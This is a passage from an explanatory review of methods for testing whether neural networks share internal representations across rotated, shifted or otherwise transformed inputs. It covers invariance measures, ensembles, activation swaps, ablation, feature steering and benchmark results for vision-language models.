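Experimenters can also compare how a network reaches its decisions on x and T(x). They can compare logits, the raw scores a classifier computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. Logits can differ even when the probabilities are the same. For example, logits of (3, 1) and (8, 6) both give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Experimenters can also compare saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the answer. They turn the map for T(x) back to the original orientation and calculate its cosine similarity to the map for x.

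*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) applied these measures to small fully connected networks that classified MNIST digits, without the 9s, at four orientations a quarter turn apart. In a separate experiment, the digits appeared in three horizontal positions. The paper compared three kinds of network, all trained on transformed copies. One had the symmetry built in, because its first layer applied the same weights to every version of the input and pooled the results. Another was an ordinary network, and the third was an ordinary network trained with a penalty on the squared difference between the logits for x and T(x).

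| Transformation | Network | Accuracy | Logit difference | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Symmetry built in | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | Ordinary | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | Ordinary with penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shift | Symmetry built in | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shift | Ordinary | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shift | Ordinary with penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

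The ordinary networks and those with built-in symmetry had nearly the same accuracy. But when a digit was rotated, the ordinary network's answers depended on different parts of the digit, and its logits changed a great deal. In a plot of its last hidden layer, rotated versions of the same digit often lay far apart, though still within the region for the correct label. Moskalev and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a separate set of features for each orientation.

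The saliency maps support that conclusion for the early layers. They cover the whole path from pixels to output, so separate early detectors that feed one shared unit later would also produce different maps. The ordinary network could still have a shared representation in a late layer.

The similarity score can also exaggerate small differences between maps, because Moskalev and colleagues kept only the pixels whose contribution was at least 90% of the maximum, then blurred the result slightly. Suppose two distant pixels contribute 1.0 and 0.88 for the upright digit and 0.88 and 1.0 for the rotated one. The full maps have a similarity of 0.99, but each reduced map keeps a different pixel, so their similarity is close to 0. The size of the logit difference is hard to interpret too, since doubling every logit quadruples it without changing any predicted label.

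The penalised networks were expected to score well, because the penalty directly reduces the logit difference and its strength was chosen so that saliency similarity reached at least 0.95. Their loss of accuracy is more informative. Moskalev and colleagues found that the penalty made the networks less sensitive to every change in the input, not just to rotation or shifts. In a linear network f(x) = Wx, for example, the penalty depends on W(x − T(x)), so gradient descent can reduce it by shrinking W, which makes the network less sensitive to all changes. They proved that the penalty alone cannot increase such a network's greatest sensitivity. In the trained networks, that sensitivity was considerably lower with each of the three penalties they tried.

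Hernández-García and colleagues used a penalty that did not reduce accuracy. They trained a convolutional network on transformed photographs from the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset and found that no layer was more invariant than the pixels. They then penalised the distance between versions of an image relative to the average distance between all images. Invariance rose with depth, except in the final layer, and accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 91.5% without the penalty. A network cannot reduce this relative distance by shrinking all its activity, which may explain why the two studies' results differ. But the studies also used different networks and images, and penalties of different strengths.

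### Learned invariance on unfamiliar images

If a network has learned a general rule for rotation, it should remain invariant to rotation when the content of the images changes. Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothes. In the ordinary networks, even slight blending made the output probabilities vary with orientation and position. The probabilities remained stable in the networks with built-in symmetry and in those trained with the penalty. However, stability did not guarantee accuracy. The penalised networks kept more of their accuracy than the ordinary ones under shifts but not under rotations.

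Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi found in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) that learned invariance can persist better than this. They pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of 18 transformations. Their sensitivity score is the distance between two versions of an image divided by the average distance between random images, so lower values mean more invariance.

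| Test images | Trained on the transformation | Trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Objects from training | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The invariance carried over almost completely to objects the networks had never seen in any version, which is stronger evidence of a general mechanism than invariance on the training objects. It was much weaker for random patterns and ordinary photographs. Speicher and colleagues measured the last hidden layer of convolutional networks, whereas Moskalev and colleagues measured the outputs of fully connected ones, so the results do not directly conflict. Both studies show that an invariance score describes a network on a particular set of images.

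### Why single-unit scores depend on the axes

The activity of a layer with 256 units is a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. Rotating that space makes each new unit a mixture of the old ones without losing any information. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested how such a rotation affects the meaning of single units. They used images in which people had marked concepts such as objects, parts and materials, and counted a unit as a detector if the regions where it was most active overlapped enough with those marked for one concept.

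Zhou, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that recognised scenes. After the rotation, individual units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. As in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the next layer can undo the change, so accuracy need not fall. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also froze the convolutional layers and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

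A rotation can also change the neuron invariance score that Jang and colleagues used. Suppose a layer has one unit for the item's identity and another for upright images, with activities (1, 1) for x and (1, 0) for T(x). The units' scores are 1 and 0. Replacing the units with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, changes the activities to (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) and the scores to 0.67 and 0. The average score falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although the replacement preserves all distances between activities and a readout can still give exactly the same answers.

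Scaled distance and linear CKA do not change under rotation, so they avoid this problem. Single-unit scores are still useful, because the 80% drop shows that units in a trained network line up with recognisable concepts far more often than random directions do. But low scores for every unit are weak evidence against a shared representation, and differences in these scores between networks may come from the axes. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training, the network had far fewer interpretable units but about the same accuracy.

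### Why an average over networks can mislead

Suppose one network scores an upright nail 2 and an inverted one 0, and another network does the reverse. Their average score is 1 in both orientations, so the average is invariant even though each network's score changes.

Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that such cancellation is systematic. An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights and whose outputs are averaged. If every network trains on all transformed versions of every item, the average output over all possible starting weights is exactly equivariant in the limit of infinite width. This holds at every moment of training and for any input, including inputs unlike the training data.

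They tested finite networks on a simple model of a magnet, a five-by-five grid whose energy stays the same after a quarter turn. On inputs very different from the training data, predictions varied across the four orientations by 82% of a typical energy for single networks and by about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks. They also trained convolutional networks on rotated images of clothes and tested them on images of digits at 16 orientations. An ensemble of 100 networks assigned the same label as it did to the unrotated digit at 15.2 of these orientations on average, compared with 12.8 for a single network.

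*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of any width. With the usual random starting weights, rotating the weights, for example by turning each filter through 90°, gives a set that is just as likely as the original. If the training data include all orientations equally often, training preserves this balance, so every possible network has an equally likely rotated partner. One partner gives the same answer to x as the other gives to T(x), and averaging over both removes the difference. The proof requires an architecture that allows rotated partners, which rules out filters with an asymmetric shape.

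The average has this symmetry even before training, so the symmetry is not evidence that any network has learned something about rotation. An experimenter who trains ten networks should calculate each network's invariance and then average the scores, rather than averaging the outputs first.

### One picture from two differently organised networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same output as each other for every input. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputting the pixel's colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, such as a skull.

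Because the inputs are positions, each hidden unit's activity can also be shown as a picture. The evolved networks seemed to build the image from a few meaningful parts. The trained networks split information about one concept among disconnected pieces and mixed these with pieces of unrelated concepts. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. When they varied single weights, individual aspects of the picture changed much more coherently in the evolved networks than in the trained ones.

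A network can draw a picture with left-right symmetry by outputting the colour at each position x. If T swaps left and right, the network should give the same colour at x and T(x). It can do this with one unit that responds only to distance from the vertical midline, or by computing each half separately. Either kind of network can produce exactly the same picture, but changing a weight might alter both halves in the first kind and only one half in the second.

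Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper and the picture networks as a toy domain. Their suggestion that fractured representations limit large models is a hypothesis. The objection from the rotation experiment also applies to their comparison, because pictures of single units and changes to single weights both depend on the choice of axes. Rotating an evolved network's hidden activity and undoing the rotation in the next layer could make the network look disorganised without changing its output. The comparison therefore shows that the two kinds of network organise their units differently, but not how much of that difference would remain under a measure that ignores the axes.

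## Intervene on internal activity, in small and large models

To test whether a network's output depends on part of its internal activity, an experimenter can change that part and check whether the output changes. Recording the activity alone can't show this.

### Similar activity that the output ignores

The shared and separate toy networks from earlier both classify shapes A and B in either orientation. An engineer could combine their seven hidden units in one layer and give the three from the shared network a weight of zero in the readout. A linear classifier trained on this layer's activity for upright shapes would label the inverted ones correctly, because the shared A and B units respond in both orientations. But the combined network's answers would come entirely from the four separate detectors, so setting the shared A unit to zero would not change any answer.

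Large models also carry information that they don't use. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, studied vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. They showed the models two views of an object and asked whether it had turned by a small, medium or large angle. For three models, they trained a linear classifier on the final-layer activity from which the model produces its answer. The classifier beat the model's own answers by 17 to 19 points, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It had the advantage of being trained on the task, but it could succeed only because the activity contained information about the angle.

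Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Readable Yet Unpredictable*) showed models a picture of a short string and asked what it would read after a half turn. Most of the models could read both the original and the rotated string when shown them, but the best model correctly predicted only 6% of the rotated strings. In Qwen3.5-VL-9B, internal activity during prediction resembled the activity for a picture of the rotated string, but the readout still favoured the original string. The prompts in both conditions mentioned rotation, which may explain some of the resemblance. This is not a transfer test, because the half turn changes the correct answer.

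### The swap test

In a swap test, also called activation patching, the experimenter copies part of the network's activity for one input into its run on another, as He and colleagues did with their recurrent networks.

1. Pick shapes that the network labels correctly in both orientations.
2. Using inverted shapes only, find a small set of units in one layer that changes the answer from B to A when their activity comes from inverted A.
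3. Run the network on upright A and record the activity of those units.
4. Run it on inverted B, replace the units' activity with the recorded values, and let the later layers finish.
5. Count how often the answer becomes A, as opposed to staying B or changing to something else.
6. Repeat the swap in the other direction, from inverted A to upright B.
7. For a ceiling, swap between two shapes in the same orientation, using new pairs. For a control, swap random sets of units of the same size.

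Step 2 selects the A and B units in the shared toy network, and the detectors for inverted A and inverted B in the separate network. The table gives the hidden activity after each swap and the resulting score, where a positive score means "A".

| Swap | Shared network | Score | Separate network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted A into inverted B | 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | +1 |
| Upright A into inverted B | 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
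| Inverted A into upright B | 1, 0, 1 | +1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

Every swap changes the shared network's output to A. The separate network outputs A only when both shapes are inverted, and otherwise gives no clear answer.

Swapping the whole layer would not distinguish the two networks, because the later layers would receive exactly what they receive for upright A, and both networks would output "A". Using upright shapes to choose the units would cause the same problem, because the chosen set could include all four separate detectors.

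Suppose a larger network recognises ten shapes and the experimenter tries each kind of swap on 200 pairs. The table shows five possible results, as the percentage of swaps that change the answer to A.

| Inverted into inverted (ceiling) | Upright into inverted | Inverted into upright | Random units | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 80% | 6% | These units carry identity for both orientations, and the output uses it |
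| 90% | 12% | 10% | 6% | These units carry identity for inverted shapes only, or code it differently for upright ones |
| 90% | 82% | 25% | 6% | Partial sharing |
| 15% | 12% | 10% | 6% | Nothing about sharing, because the units carry too little of the identity |
| 90% | 84% | 80% | 78% | Nothing about these units in particular, because almost any set of this size works |

A cross-orientation score is easier to interpret as a fraction of the distance from the control to the ceiling. For swaps from upright to inverted, that fraction is (84 − 6)/(90 − 6), or about 0.93, in the first row and (12 − 6)/(90 − 6), or about 0.07, in the second.

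Partial sharing can arise when the same units respond more weakly to one version. Suppose the A and B units have an activity of 1 for upright shapes but 0.3 for inverted ones, and a separate detector for upright B subtracts another 0.5 from the score. Copying upright A into inverted B gives a score of +1, so the answer becomes A. Copying inverted A into upright B gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the answer stays B.

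The random control matters most when there are few possible answers. With ten shapes, a swap that merely damages the network will rarely produce the answer A, but with two shapes it may produce it half the time. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and attaches a position code to each one. The researchers gave every patch the position code of its mirror-image column, without changing any pixels. Three models were then asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, and they gave the same answer as for a truly mirrored image in 84–93% of cases.

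Shifting the position code by half the width of the image also changed most answers, so that result is not strong evidence on its own that the code determines the answer. Random rearrangements of the code provided a better comparison. They changed the answer more often, by 19 to 31 percentage points, when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it. The position code therefore carries information about left and right, but some of the original effect came from disruption. Mirroring an image changes the correct answer to these questions, so the experiment does not test whether a model represents a mirrored object as the same object.

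### Removing the units that one version needs

Ablation tests whether a network needs certain units, whereas a swap tests whether their activity is enough to change the answer. Removing the A unit from the shared toy network lowers the score for A to 0 in both orientations. Removing the upright-A detector from the separate network lowers the score for upright A to 0 but leaves the score for inverted A at +1.

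In a larger network, the experimenter finds the units whose removal most lowers accuracy on upright nails, then tests other images with those units removed. Accuracy on inverted nails shows whether recognizing both orientations depends on the same units, and accuracy on other shapes shows whether the damage is specific to nails. Here are made-up results for three networks that each score about 95% on each type of image when intact.

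| Units removed | Upright nails | Inverted nails | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random units, any of the networks | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| 50 units that upright nails need, network 1 | 20% | 26% | 91% |
| 50 units that upright nails need, network 2 | 20% | 91% | 92% |
| 50 units that upright nails need, network 3 | 20% | 24% | 22% |

Network 1 seems to use the same units for nails in both orientations, and network 2 seems to use different ones. In network 3, the chosen units may detect edges, which are used to recognize every shape, so the damage to inverted nails is not evidence of a shared representation of nails. The experimenter should also choose units using inverted nails and test the effect on upright ones, because recognizing upright nails could depend on units that are not needed for inverted nails.

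Setting a unit to zero can do more than remove information. If a unit's activity is always 6 for a nail and 5 for other shapes, a value of 0 is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Setting it to 5.5 would remove the information about nails and keep the activity in its usual range. The unit could also be set to its activity for a different item.

### Unusual activity and backup pathways

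Swaps can also produce activity that no real input would. In the shared network, copying only the A unit from upright A into inverted B gives (1, 1, 0), as if the network had received both shapes at once. The toy readout gives this a score of 0, but a real network with further nonlinear layers might respond unpredictably, so its answer would be weak evidence about how it processes ordinary shapes. Copying both identity units instead gives (1, 0, 0), the network's normal activity for inverted A. To check whether swapping causes problems, researchers can replace the units' activity for one image of B with their activity for another. If the answer often changes, the swap itself is disrupting the network.

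Backup pathways can hide what a unit does. If a network has two copies of the A unit and answers "A" when either is active, removing one copy doesn't change the answer, even though the network normally uses both. Removing both reveals their role. A backup that works for only one orientation is more misleading. Suppose the same units normally encode the identity of both upright and inverted nails, but the network also has spare detectors for inverted ones. Removing the shared units would impair recognition of upright nails only, so the network would appear to process the two orientations separately.

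There is evidence of backups in vision-language models. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers removed the object order supplied by the vision part of the model, and a second record of that order in the language part partly took over. In their own experiments, mirroring the positions in the language part changed at most 2.8% of the left–right answers that had been correct for both the original and the mirrored image. They point out that this does not rule out that those positions could carry direction on their own, because the position code in the vision part was still intact. An ablation or swap with no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one with a specific effect.

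### One task in pictures and in text

The most detailed work on shared processing in large models compares how they handle pictures and text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models (Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) five tasks, each in a picture and a text version. In the counting task, for example, a model was given either a picture of several objects or a list such as "book tree book cup", and had to count the trees. The other tasks were arithmetic, finding the colour of an object from its position, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene.

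For each version of each task, the researchers estimated how much each neuron and attention head affected the model's answer. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the input. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of neurons and heads that preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. To test a set, they replaced the activity of every other component with its activity on a question with a different answer. On average, the smallest set contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures.

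The researchers split each set by position in the input and measured the overlap between the picture and text sets. Overlap is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either, adjusted so that random sets score 0. Before this adjustment, two sets of 100 components with 20 in common would have an overlap of 20/180, or 11%. The researchers also swapped the sets, for example by having a model answer a text question using the components it needed to process the question in the picture version.

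| Position in the input | Average overlap | Result of exchanging the components |
|---|---|---|
| The picture, or the text that replaces it | about 0% | Performance fell to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The last position, where the answer forms | 38% | Little change |

Unlike the swap test described above, the exchange changes which components are working instead of copying activity from one run to another. It shows that the components for one format can also handle the other, but not that they use the same code in both.

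For the question, only 12% of the components were the same, yet the two sets were interchangeable. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components do similar work, so overlap can be a misleading measure of shared processing. When several components can do the same job, a search for the smallest sufficient set may find different ones for each format, which makes the processing look more separate than it is. The same could happen in a comparison of upright and inverted nails. The result for the pictures and the text that replaced them is less precise than the others, because no single word corresponds to a single patch of an image and the researchers had to ignore position.

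They then tested whether the models could make use of more text-like activity for pictures. The activity for a picture became more similar to the activity for the matching text in later layers, perhaps too late to help with the question. The researchers copied the picture activity from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap with text. This figure probably exaggerates the gain, because it comes from the best of many pairs of layers. But the same procedure helped less with text in about 79% of the settings, so the extra processing alone does not seem to explain the gain. Repeating the copying lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to the activity becoming less and less like what the model had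 learned to handle.

Switching from a picture to text changes the input much more than rotating the picture does. Text doesn't pass through the vision encoder, while pictures of upright and inverted nails both do, and they produce the same number of patches. So the fact that pictures and text don't overlap in early processing doesn't imply that a model processes upright and inverted nails separately. The interchangeable components in later processing show that a model can reach a common stage even from very different inputs.

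### Eyes in text drawings, code and prose

In *Circuits Updates* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for activity common to three kinds of text: faces drawn with keyboard characters, faces written in SVG (code that describes a picture as circles, lines and other shapes), and ordinary prose. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

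In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature responded to the eyes in a keyboard drawing, to the circles that formed the eyes in SVG code stripped of comments and labels, and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. An @ sign did not activate the feature on its own, but did after a few characters had established the top of a head. In a drawing of a dog, the responses of features like this one changed little with the colour or size of the shapes. When the researchers moved the line of code for one eye above the line for the body, the feature stopped responding to that eye, although the picture might look much the same.

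To test whether such features affect the output, the researchers used steering, adding a feature's direction to the model's activity or subtracting it. They gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar picture. Without steering, it drew another smiling face. When they subtracted a "say smile" feature, it drew a frown, and when they subtracted the feature at about half that strength, it drew a straight mouth. Subtracting the same feature also turned the smile in a keyboard drawing into a frown. Adding a "say cat" feature produced ears and whiskers. The researchers had found the steering features by looking for ones that were active on plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats.

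This is evidence that directions found in prose affect how a model draws in other formats. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises eyes in the same way across formats, because the features that steered best were mostly not those that responded to the drawings. A feature such as "say smile" promotes the next word or shape, so it is close to the output, where some sharing is expected anyway. Tarng and colleagues give examples without success rates and describe the work as preliminary. In a later *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will work.

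Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, found directions for many kinds of object in LLaVA-NeXT and showed that editing them changes the model's response to images. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, researchers took a direction for "red" from a text-only model and added it to a multimodal model's activity for a yellow-orange image. At a strength of about 25 the model still reported yellow-orange, at 50 orange, and at 75 red. The intermediate answer suggests that the direction combined with the colour in the image and did not simply make the word "red" more likely. Adding random directions of the same length would be a useful control.

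### Recent models on rotated and recoloured images

None of these interventions swapped an object's identity between upright and inverted images. Most evidence about large models and transformed images is behavioural. Ollikka's comparison of people and networks used computer-drawn images of 51 objects, each shown upright and in unusual poses. Viewers chose between the right name and one wrong name, so guessing would score 50%.

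| Viewer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40-millisecond view | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Another vision network, EfficientNet, had got nearly half of the unusual poses wrong, which may have made the test harder for networks than for people. Gemini scored less than 5 points lower on those poses than on the rest, while GPT-4o scored 18 points lower and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32 points lower.

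Newer models do well at naming familiar objects. Qiu and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose an object's name from seven options. Every model scored at least 94.5% on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. But each question showed the original image alongside the rotated one, so a model could have answered from the original alone.

That shortcut doesn't work when they ask whether one image is a rotation of the other. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% on photographs, 92% on sketches and 76% on the characters from 50 scripts. Qiu and colleagues attribute such declines to reliance on familiar content. Their results for changes of size fit this explanation, since GPT-5.2 scored 99% on printed English letters and 80% on the 50 scripts. For rotation, though, it did no better on printed English letters (74%) than on the scripts, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole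 explanation.

Several tests measure whether models can detect the rotation itself. In *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025), models had to identify whether a photograph was upright or rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. GPT-5 was right on 100% of upright images, 81% of upside-down ones, 41% of those rotated by 90° and 59% of those rotated by 270°. People scored at least 97% on all four. A network with a perfectly invariant code could recognise every object and still have to guess its orientation, so these errors are not evidence against a shared representation of the objects.

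Researchers who test models on recoloured objects also tend to ask about the colour rather than the object. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most models scored around 30% when naming the colours of abnormally coloured objects. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used 469 recoloured images, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the strawberry was. The question names the object, so a correct answer does not show that the model would have recognised the strawberry without being told what it was.

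### Why unknown training data weakens the inference

The companies that build the largest models publish little about their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it excluded the transformed items. Ollikka's paper notes that Gemini may have trained on more images of rotated objects than other models did, or even on the test objects, whose 3D models were available online. Gemini may therefore have succeeded by recognizing familiar views.

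*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that further training on rotated images removed the errors that rotation had caused in Gemma-3. Someone who tested the resulting model without knowing about this training might conclude that it had transferred what it had learned from upright images to rotated ones.

This uncertainty makes a pass much weaker evidence. In the earlier calculation, a network without a shared representation would pass only 5% of the time, so a pass raised the probability of a shared representation from 50% to 95%. Suppose instead that such a network would pass 5% of the time if the training data contained no rotated versions of the test objects, and 90% of the time if it contained some. If the experimenter thinks both cases are equally likely, a network without a shared representation has a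 47.5% chance of passing. If a network with one still passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.475), or about 67%.

Newly invented objects reduce the problem, because no training set can contain them at any angle, but a model may still have learned from rotated images of similar objects. It is better to use a model with published training data, or to train one on images that show some categories only upright.

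Interventions depend less on knowing what a model was trained on. If swapping the activity of a few units between upright and inverted shapes reliably swaps the model's answers, and swapping random units does not, the model has a shared representation whatever its training contained. But the result would not show whether the model extended what it had learned from upright shapes or learned from labelled examples of both. Outside researchers can also run this test only on models with published weights, because it requires access to internal activity.
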